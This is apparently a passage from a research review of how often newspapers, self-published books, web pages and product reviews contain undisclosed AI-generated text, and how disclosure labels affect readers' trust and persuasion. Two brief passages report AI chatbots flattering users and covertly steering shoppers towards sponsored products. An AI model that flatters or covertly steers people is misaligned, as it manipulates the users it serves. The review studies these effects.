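For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

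The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Seven of them (3.5%) disclosed the use of AI. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 7%. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they report checking 100 flagged articles, five of which disclosed AI use.

Russell and colleagues also report that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use. That figure describes newspapers' policies, not labels on articles. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI and two had one that prohibited it. The researchers found no policy for the other 186. The 94% combines these 186 with the two that prohibited AI.

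Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged weather reports more often than articles on any other subject. Advance Publications, which owns several regional newspapers, appears to use AI for most of its weather reports and discloses this. The study also traced the work of ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, chosen because Pangram had flagged several of their recent articles. The flagged share of their work rose from zero before ChatGPT to about 40% in 2025, and none of them disclosed any AI use to readers.

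The audit also found an extreme case of invented bylines in the Argonaut, a newspaper that, according to Russell and colleagues, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles by AI "reporters".

Most of these newspapers probably broke no law, because American publishers had no general duty to label AI-generated text and the EU's duty did not yet apply. Some of the mixed articles may also have been human drafts that a chatbot polished. The 3.5% therefore measures how often newspapers told readers about AI, whether or not a rule required it.

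The researchers checked the accuracy of 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. An editor who checked the facts would have caught many of these errors, so some of the publishers would have struggled to qualify for the EU's editorial exception.

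The medical journal *JAMA Network Open* has an AI disclosure policy, but *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that only a small number of papers there acknowledged AI use. A detector had flagged 11.2% of the journal's publications as of March 2025.

The newspaper team's website, AI News Audit (2025), has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and checked the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. Its announcement does not include a new disclosure count.

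### Books, reviews and web pages

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The novels were released between January 2023 and March 2026 and sold as e-books on Amazon. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20.0% of the novels, and a smaller amount in another 17.1%.

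The researchers state that none of the novels carried a disclosure about AI-generated text, but their paper's main text does not explain how they checked. The novelists may still have told Amazon, which keeps KDP disclosures private, so outsiders cannot measure how many publishers obey its rule.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 fiction and non-fiction Amazon e-books through the same detector. The share with AI text was close to zero until 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. This is much higher than the share among the novels, partly because AI text was especially common in non-fiction such as travel guides. Chakrabarty and colleagues also included books from earlier years and left out those that hardly sold.

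The marketing agency Graphite ran a random sample of 55,400 English-language web articles and lists through three AI detectors. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), about half of new articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. Graphite counted AI-assisted passages towards this total. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites a lower estimate from another team, which found that AI had generated or assisted about 35% of new English-language pages in the Internet Archive by mid-2025.

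Product reviews have the lowest share. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* describes a test of the company's own detector on reviews of 500 best-selling products. The detector flagged 909 of nearly 30,000 reviews, according to Retail TouchPoints. Flagged reviews may still be genuine. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that some non-native English speakers use AI to word their reviews accurately, and that Amazon and Trustpilot said they would allow AI-assisted reviews.

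| Texts | Detector | Share flagged | Checked for disclosure | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | Pangram | 9.1% | 200 flagged articles | 7 |
| Self-published novels (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Pangram | 37.1%, including 20.0% with more than a quarter AI text | 14,419, method unclear | 0 |
| Amazon e-books released in 2025 (Reimers and Waldfogel) | Pangram | Over 60% at the peak | None reported | – |
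| Web articles (Axios) | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% | None reported | – |
| Amazon product reviews (Pangram) | Pangram | 3% | None reported | – |

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has identified 3,006 "AI content farms". The list cannot be used to estimate how often websites disclose their use of AI, because it includes only websites that fail to disclose it clearly.

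### How detector errors change the estimates

A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI-generated text (a false negative). If p is the true share of AI-generated texts, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Researchers who know s and f can work backwards to the true share:

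p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* mentions it when arguing that a detector's score is a noisy measurement rather than a label.

Russell and colleagues estimated f by testing Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write them. It flagged five, or 0.1%. If it also caught every AI-generated article, the correction would reduce the newspaper share only from 9.1% to 9.0%. If it caught only 80%, the true share would be

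(9.1% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%) ≈ 11.3%.

False positives matter more when AI-generated text is rare. Suppose a detector catches every AI-generated product review but also wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it flags 3% of all reviews, only about 2% are AI-generated, and about a third of the flagged reviews are human-written. Detectors may well do worse on reviews than on news, because reviews are short, and they can also do worse on unfamiliar material. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector that was almost perfect on the kind of reviews it had learned from but did worse on a separate collection of Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

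Long books create a different problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues put a novel in the "no AI text" group only if Pangram flagged none of its passages. They cite a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a human-written novel, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

Some of the 17.1% of novels flagged as having a little AI text may therefore contain none. False positives are unlikely to explain a novel with more than a quarter of its text flagged, so the 20.0% figure for those novels is more reliable. It rises to 24.9% if the threshold is lowered to more than 10% of the text, and falls to 15.0% if it is raised to more than half.

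False negatives are harder to measure because nobody knows how publishers produced the texts that a detector misses. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an experiment on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of the text a model wrote from an ordinary prompt, but only 3% after the model had extra training on a particular author's works. These audits would largely miss publishers who imitate human writing this way.

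Reimers and Waldfogel have a check that does not depend on a detector. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all the growth, its share of releases would be about (300,000 − 100,000) ÷ 300,000, or 67%, which is close to what Pangram found. According to FlowingData, Amazon says its own data show less growth, but it would not share the figures.

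False positives also make disclosure look rarer than it is, because human-written articles have no AI use to disclose. In a separate test, the detector GPTZero classified as human-written 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged. If the same proportion of the 200 hand-checked articles were human-written, about 157 AI-written articles would remain, and the seven disclosures would put the newspapers' disclosure rate at 4.5% instead of 3.5%.

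The finding that newspapers rarely disclose AI is more certain than the exact share of AI text. However, employees of Pangram's maker helped write the newspaper study. Most of the other audits also used Pangram, so its errors could affect them too.

### Amazon reviewers who suspect AI

Dibia examined what readers write when they suspect AI use in books without a label. In February and March 2026, he collected 1,577 Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories, ranging from generative AI and computer security to gardening and American history.

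Dibia had a language model, GPT-5.2, score each of the 863 reviews that gave one to three stars from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. He instructed the model not to give a high score merely because the book was about AI. He counted a score of 5 or more as suspicion, and 38 reviews (4.4%) met that threshold. A second model agreed closely with the first on a sample of reviews, but two of the 38 did not accuse the author of using AI. One of these, from 2018, speculated that the author had not written the book himself, which at the time would have meant a human ghostwriter.

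Suspicion was concentrated in reviews of books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%) expressed it. All 13 were reviews of the same three books. Gardening came second, at 5.7%, and American history last, at 0.8%.

Dibia sorted the remaining 36 reviews by the main evidence that each reviewer gave.

| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style, such as many dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
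| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| None given | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images or chatbot formatting | 4 |
| An author who could not be traced or seemed not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A style unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Readers' evidence that a book is AI-written varies greatly in quality. One reviewer of a herbal guide wrote that its author did not exist and that it showed photographs of the wrong plants, and other readers can check both claims. Style is a weaker clue. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people recognised AI-generated self-descriptions only 50–52% of the time, which is close to chance. People who use language models every day do much better, and some of them probably read books about AI.

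At least two of the reviewers' accusations of AI writing were wrong, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. These reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, self-help or history. Readers of AI books may be quicker to suspect AI, or those books may contain more AI-generated text.

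### Why the ratings do not show an effect of AI

Reviewers who suspected AI gave one star in 68.4% of their reviews, compared with 50.1% of other critical reviews. They also complained more about shallow content and poor presentation.

Dibia's results do not show that suspicion lowered the ratings. A gardener who finds the wrong plants in a guide may give it one star for the errors and only then conclude that AI wrote it. She might have given a human author the same rating for the same mistakes. Dibia also searched for suspicion only in reviews with three stars or fewer. This leaves out readers who suspected AI but gave four or five stars, so the data cannot show whether suspicious readers give lower ratings overall.

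Showing that AI use itself caused the low ratings is even harder, because Dibia did not know which books contained AI-generated text. A detector would not settle the question, because if it disagreed with a reader, he could not tell which was wrong.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that books with detected AI text averaged 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46 for books without it. But less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI, and their books might have received lower ratings even without it. To address this problem for the number of ratings, which they use to estimate how many people read a book, they compared books by the same author. Just over a third of the gap in the number of ratings between AI and human books remained.

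Suspicion of AI writing does not seem to have hurt sales among the bestsellers. The book that attracted the most suspicion, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars, although half of the 18 critical reviews Dibia collected for it blamed AI. Books that at least one reviewer suspected of being AI-written ranked no lower on Amazon's bestseller lists than the others. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so his data would omit any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

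Sales measure reliance better than ratings do. In the sample of novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, those with more than a quarter AI text rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. One of these novels sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. The researchers suggest that a lack of disclosure may have helped such books compete, but they had no data to test this. A test would require an experiment in which readers see the same text with and without a label.

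### What a missing label tells a reader

These audits also help estimate how likely it is that an unlabeled text was written by a person, when some AI-generated texts carry a label.

Let p again be the share of texts that are AI-generated, and let d be the share of those that carry a label. If nobody labels human writing by mistake, the chance that an unlabelled text is AI-generated is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

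Suppose that 300 of 1,000 articles are AI-generated, so p = 0.30. If publishers label 5% of them, 15 articles carry a label and 285 do not. Together with the 700 human articles, that makes 985 without a label, and the chance that one of these is AI-generated is

285 ÷ 985 ≈ 29%.

Before looking for a label, a reader would have estimated a 30% chance that an article was AI-written. Finding no label barely changes that estimate. If she assumes that a human wrote every unlabelled article, she will be wrong about 285 of them.

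If publishers label 90% of the AI-generated articles, only 30 remain unlabelled, and the chance falls to

30 ÷ 730 ≈ 4%.

A missing label is good evidence of human authorship when most AI text is disclosed, but American newspapers disclose little of theirs. The audit found that 9.1% of text was AI-written and that 3.5% of this AI text was disclosed. At those rates, a missing label lowers the chance that a text is AI-written only from 9.1% to 8.8%.

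The more text AI writes, the larger the share of it publishers must label to keep unlabelled text mostly human-written. If AI writes 60% of texts and publishers label 90% of those, an unlabelled text has a 13% chance of being AI-generated. To bring this down to 5%, publishers would have to label about 96% of their AI texts. If AI writes 30% of texts, labelling 88% of those is enough.

Even if every publisher obeys a disclosure law, much AI-generated text may remain unlabelled because the law doesn't cover it. The EU exempts text that a competent person has reviewed, as well as novels and ordinary product descriptions. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 articles are AI-generated, and that the law requires labels on only 100 of them. If every publisher complies, 200 of the 900 unlabelled articles, or 22%, are AI-generated. A reader who knows that the law requires labels, but not that it has exceptions,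 could easily assume that people wrote all 900.

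## Experiments on what a label does to readers

Researchers measure a label's effect by giving people the same text and choosing at random who sees the label. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is due to the label. This avoids the problem with Amazon ratings, where bad writing may both make readers suspect AI and lower the score. Most of these experiments use news, policy arguments or fiction, and few use the kinds of text that sellers publish.

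### Perceived accuracy

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each. Half the headlines were true and half were false. People had written half of the 16, and ChatGPT had written the rest. Some participants saw no labels, some saw accurate ones, and some saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on headlines that people had written. Half the participants rated accuracy on a six-point scale, and the others said how likely they were to share each headline.

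The label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-generated headlines by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33). Mislabeling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by about as much. Without labels, participants rated the AI headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the lower ratings came from the label rather than the writing.

The label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made readers more sceptical without helping them tell true headlines from false ones. A "false" label had about three times the effect.

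Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, repeated the test with a better sample. Their 3,861 participants came from a panel recruited from randomly selected British addresses, whereas most such experiments use volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

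The label reduced perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. Support for the policy fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.11 to a rise of 0.06, so any loss of support was probably smaller than the loss of perceived accuracy.

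The result for support has a weakness, because the researchers asked about support only after participants had read an article, and every participant read one. They therefore could not tell whether the article had persuaded anybody. If it had not, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

The label lowered perceived accuracy by an average of 0.16 points. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the effect was 0.16 points smaller among them, so the label must have lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in mid-2024, when 53% of those they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. The effect may be smaller now that more people know about generative AI.

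### Trust in the author

In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found less trust in people and organisations that disclosed AI use than in those that did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the effect sizes but no margins of error. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments.

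These percentages are much larger than the fall in perceived accuracy, although the scales are not directly comparable. One reason may be that the questions are about a person's conduct. A student can think a professor who grades with AI is neglecting her job, even if the grade is right.

In the Japanese experiment by Nakano and colleagues, all the texts were AI-generated, but participants were told that AI had written or edited anywhere from 0% to 100% of the sentences. Participants rated the author lower as the stated share rose. Writers of letters and other social messages lost 2.0 points more than writers of descriptive texts such as tutorials, on a trustworthiness scale with a range of 36 points. Product descriptions and buying guides are closer to tutorials than to letters, so their writers may lose less.

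Readers of descriptive texts, by contrast, most often complained that AI use cast doubt on the author's credibility and expertise. One participant approved of using AI to find specialised information but could not tell whether the author had checked it. Participants who read that AI had written 0% of a text often praised the author's skill and sincerity. This suggests that a "human-written" mark might help an author even where nobody labels AI text.

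Creative writing shows a similar penalty. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Disclosure lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce the penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes worked reliably.

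Disclosure does not always lower readers' ratings. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts gave research summaries higher ratings for trust and quality when the summaries disclosed the use of a language model. Many of them supported disclosure as a professional norm. When they did not know who had written a summary, they looked for signs of AI, such as the word "delve", instead of judging the science.

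### Persuasion, learning and willingness to pay

The best test of persuasion measures people's opinions before and after they read a text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read an argument for it written by GPT-4o, and rated it again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

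The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to +1.96. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the persuasive effect (1.73 ÷ 9.74). Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the small difference was not simply due to people missing the label.

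The AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points compared with the human expert label, but this result was less certain, with an interval from a loss of 2.89 to a gain of 0.80. Older participants, however, did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. The wording may also have helped the AI, since "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated".

Other experiments had different results, partly because they measured persuasion differently. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. Such judgements can differ from changes of opinion. In another experiment in the review, people who learned that AI had written a piece of advice thought the adviser less competent but were just as willing to use or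 share the advice.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. A basic AI label had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot, perhaps because they already knew it was an AI. An explicit warning about flattery lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

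*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which people retained 17% less information from a public health message if it disclosed at the start that AI had generated it. This is a reason to be cautious about labeling accurate health advice, because readers who doubt a message may pay less attention to it.

Abel and Johnson found a smaller loss of the same kind in their short-story experiment, where readers who believed that ChatGPT had written the story were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line. The researchers could also rule out an effect of the label larger than 0.18 standard deviations on how much money or work readers offered for the ending. Readers' ratings of the story fell by more than that.

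Abel and Johnson asked for these offers halfway through the story, when readers already wanted to know what happened next. A label on a book's sales page reaches people before they have read anything, and it might have a greater effect on whether they start.

#### Subscriptions and source-checking

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, studied two decisions by news readers in a laboratory. All the articles involved AI. Participants first read four articles without a notice, then eight with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. After each article, they could spend a token to see its source. They did not know that the supply of tokens was unlimited. After every four articles, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that supposedly published them.

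| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The results suggest that even a short notice makes readers check sources more, and that a long one also makes them less willing to subscribe. But the researchers analysed only 34 people, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Everyone read the articles without a notice first, so some of the change may have come from practice or boredom. In interviews, participants said they had checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, and they gave lack of trust as their main reason for not subscribing.

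Source-checking is the most encouraging of these outcomes for supporters of labels, because it can help readers tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones.

### The shortage of evidence on shopping

Few experiments appear to have tested AI labels on product reviews or book descriptions, although much AI-generated text is sold in shops or used there to sell something. Abel and Johnson wrote in January 2025 that nobody had yet studied how labels affect book sales.

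*Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025) tested an AI-generated advertisement with and without a disclosure on 304 participants. The disclosure made people more aware of AI and more alert to the advertiser's attempt to persuade them. This lowered trust in the advertisement and the company in one way but raised it in another, possibly because some people gave the company credit for openness. The researchers did not measure purchases.

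Two studies of shopping come close to the subject. *First Impressions* (2026) examines how AI summaries of customer reviews affect people's intention to buy, and whether reading the summary before the reviews makes a difference. It does not compare labelled and unlabelled summaries. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered many of the 2,012 participants towards sponsored products. Labels modelled on those that online shops already use did not make the steering clear enough to shoppers. This suggests that labels can fail when people are shopping, but these shoppers knew they were talking to AI and did not notice the commercial motive.

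The news and advertising studies that *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews all used American, Dutch or British participants, so they cannot show how shoppers respond in China, which has the broadest labelling rules.

### Why trust can fall while persuasion does not

Abel and Johnson's experiment shows this gap most clearly, because the same people who rated the story lower were willing to give up as much for it. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant fall in perceived accuracy either, so their study shows that labelled text can still persuade, but not that it persuades readers who trust it less.

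Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the text itself persuaded readers. They had asked GPT-4o for arguments based on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. They did not test this explanation by comparing such arguments with personal stories.

If they are right, the finding may not apply to customer reviews. "These boots kept my feet dry for 200 kilometres" is persuasive only if somebody walked 200 kilometres in them. A label could make the review much less persuasive by leading readers to doubt the walk, but an argument for importing cheaper medicines would be just as strong with a label.

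People may also use different standards to judge an author and a text. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) proposes that disclosure lowers trust by making a person's work seem less typical, then less committed and finally less authentic. People raised these concerns in written interviews, and the results of a short-scenario experiment and its replication fitted the proposed sequence. The researchers assigned disclosure at random but only measured the three perceptions, so their order is less certain than the fall in trust. None of the three concerns whether an argument is sound, and a reader can think an author lazy and still accept her conclusion.

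Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that views on policy are more stable than first impressions of an article. This is plausible for basic income, but it cannot explain the results of Gallegos and colleagues, who deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm views and changed participants' views by almost ten points.

Finally, the effect may exist but be too small to detect. Suppose that readers who find a text 4% less accurate are also 4% less persuaded by it. The arguments that Gallegos and colleagues used would then lose

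9.74 × 4% ≈ 0.4 points.

They designed their study to detect a difference of 3 points with about 1,500 people. The sample needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take roughly (3 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 56 times as many people, or about 84,000. All of these results are therefore compatible with a small loss of persuasion, but a loss that small would hardly protect readers from a misleading text.

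### What the label says

In a second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi tested what readers think "AI-generated" means. They gave some participants a definition before showing them labelled headlines.

| Definition of "AI-generated" that participants read | Effect on accuracy and sharing ratings (six-point scales) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 (interval −0.18 to −0.03) |
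| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 (interval −0.16 to −0.01) |

Participants who saw no definition reacted much like those who read that AI had done everything. This is the best-tested explanation for why the label made articles seem less accurate, because the researchers assigned the definitions at random. A bare "AI-generated" label can therefore mislead readers about an article that a journalist planned and sourced.

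Explaining more does not always help. Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only done the proofreading, and trust still fell each time. The results are compatible if people believe AI editing doesn't make a headline less accurate but still think less of the person who used it.

The detailed notice in Prajod and colleagues' study listed the tasks AI had performed, mentioned human approval and gave an address for reporting errors. About two thirds of participants preferred it to the one-line version, although it was associated with fewer subscriptions. Some thought people would skip it, as they skip cookie notices. Most of those who preferred the short notice suggested adding a link or icon for people who wanted more detail.

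A list of sources may be the most useful addition to a label. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers found labelled news articles less trustworthy than unlabelled ones, but the difference was much smaller when the label came with a list of the sources the AI had used. Sources also give readers something to check, unlike a description of how the article was produced.

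A label can warn readers that a text may mislead them instead of telling them that AI wrote it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises research that compared these two kinds of label on social media posts. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the AI label alone did little to discourage people from engaging with them. This fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that "false" works better than "AI-generated". A "false" label is harder to apply, however, because somebody must first establish that the text is false, whereas a publisher knows whether it used AI.

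### Does naming a responsible person help?

The EU exempts a reviewed text from labelling if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher could instead keep the label and add that a person checked the text, hoping readers would trust it more.

Most attempts to preserve trust by telling readers about human involvement have failed. Trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that in tests of different notices, learning about AI use affected people more than any reassurance about human checks. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues, who found that people trusted answers more if they believed a doctor had written them, but not significantly more if the answers were attributed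 to a doctor assisted by AI.

Altay and Gilardi's definitions are the main exception. Readers did not penalise a headline if they understood that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources for an AI draft. That journalist contributes before the AI writes anything, while a reviewer comes in only at the end. Readers may value a person who directs the work more than one who approves it.

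The notices that Prajod and colleagues used mention "a human journalist" or "human editors" without naming anyone, so the study did not test a label such as "Written by AI and checked by Maria Silva, paediatric nurse". A name and a profession would let readers check whether the reviewer exists and is qualified, but would also give a dishonest publisher a reason to invent a reviewer.

### Effects on unlabelled text

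A label on one text could make the unlabelled text beside it seem more reliable. Researchers have found this with warnings on false news and call it the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after people learn how the labelling works.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with AI labels and did not find it. In their second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points when labelled ones appeared among them, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.11. Labels also had no significant effect on general trust in the news. Altay and Gilardi suggest that people already assume unlabelled headlines are human-written, in which case they learn nothing new from a missing label.

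Labels may affect people differently when they are on images. LeeYouk describes a study in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. If labels on text had the same effect, partial labelling would be harmful, because most AI-generated newspaper articles carry no label and a missing label is almost no evidence that a human wrote the article.

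The penalty for text labelled as AI-written can also be larger when it appears alongside human-written text. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also describes, people read identical human-written Airbnb host profiles. They trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they believed the set contained both kinds. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result for headlines. AI labels lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, but by 3.6 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels. Online shops contain both kinds of text, so the larger penalty is probably more relevant to them.

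### Do labels punish honest publishers?

A publisher loses trust when it labels its AI-generated text. If only conscientious publishers obey a disclosure rule, they are therefore at a disadvantage to competitors that don't label theirs.

Schilke and Reimann reply that trust fell further in their experiments when somebody else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Long similarly found that disclosing AI use at the start made a health message less credible but protected the reputation of the institution behind it, while a later revelation damaged that reputation.

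*AI-washing* (2025) extends the point to buying. Participants were much less willing (by 0.78 standard deviations) to buy from a company that they learned had falsely denied using AI than from one whose denial was true. The dishonest company had both lied and used AI, so this comparison does not show how much better it would have done by admitting the AI use.

The risk of exposure deters a publisher only if exposure is likely enough. Let D be the trust it loses by disclosing, E the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. Silence costs q × E on average, so it is the better choice for a publisher concerned only with trust whenever

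q < D ÷ E.

If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, staying silent does less expected damage unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. Readers alone are unlikely to create that much risk. Long's participants did not suspect AI when a professional-quality message did not mention it. A researcher's account from the University of Michigan describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people. Most did not consider that a personal message might be AI-generated unless someone told them.

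A better reply is that if every publisher of AI-generated text has to label it, and the rule is enforced, an honest publisher no longer loses readers to one that uses the same tools without saying so. It still loses some to human writers, since *The transparency dilemma* reports a penalty for mandatory as well as voluntary disclosure. But it is fair for readers who prefer human writing to choose it, and human writers have costs that a chatbot's user avoids.

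The objection remains strong for publishers that check their work, because a label leads readers to doubt them as much as they doubt careless ones. The EU's exception for reviewed text reduces this unfairness but leaves readers with less information.

The penalty may also shrink. Participants in Nakano and colleagues' experiment who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and Wang and colleagues' short explanation removed about two thirds of the loss in perceived accuracy. Schilke and Reimann still found a penalty among frequent users of AI, and they say in an article for the University of Arizona that whether the penalty will fade is unclear.

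### Would people notice the labels?

In survey experiments, researchers pay people to read a short text and question them about it immediately afterward. A shopper comparing kettles on a phone may never see the label, so the experiments could exaggerate its effect.

Prajod and colleagues put a disclosure notice at the top of each article in their study and told people to read it first, but 6 of 40 participants (15%) later said they had missed it or not read it in at least one session. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 7% to 29%. It is presumably higher among people reading at home without instructions.

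Nakano and colleagues' design is especially open to this criticism because they highlighted the supposedly AI-written sentences and then repeated the questionnaire. People who answer the same questions before and after learning one new fact can easily guess that it is supposed to affect their answers.

If inattentive readers are unaffected, the average effect of a label is

share of readers who notice it × effect on those who notice.

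If a label lowers perceived accuracy by 0.16 points among readers who see it, and one reader in five sees it, the average loss across all readers is 0.03 points. So the trust penalties in these experiments are probably larger than those most publishers would experience.

Almost everyone who saw the AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' study believed it, but it made no detectable difference to how persuasive the text was. A label that fewer people notice is unlikely to have a larger effect.

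Defenders of the experiments can also point out that lawmakers can require prominent labels. The EU wants readers to receive the information by the time they first see the text, which is closer to the experimental conditions than a notice in the terms of use. And Wang and colleagues found an effect even though their label came at the end of the article.

Neither side can show how readers respond to a label after months of exposure. Readers who see it every day might stop noticing it, or learn from experience that labelled pages contain more mistakes. A large shop could find out by showing labels to a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two halves buy and return. Publishers already tell Amazon which of their books contain AI-generated text, so it has the information it would need to run this test.

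### Should AI-assisted writing be exempt?

KDP does not require publishers to disclose AI-assisted text, and the European Commission does not treat standard editing as generating new content. These exemptions are based on the assumption that a writer who has AI polish her text still presents her own views in much the same way.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. A chatbot then wrote its own version from the writer's numerical rating of the issue, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit the result. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

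On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 23.4 points more informative and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers were also much more likely to think the writers were well educated. Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI text only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

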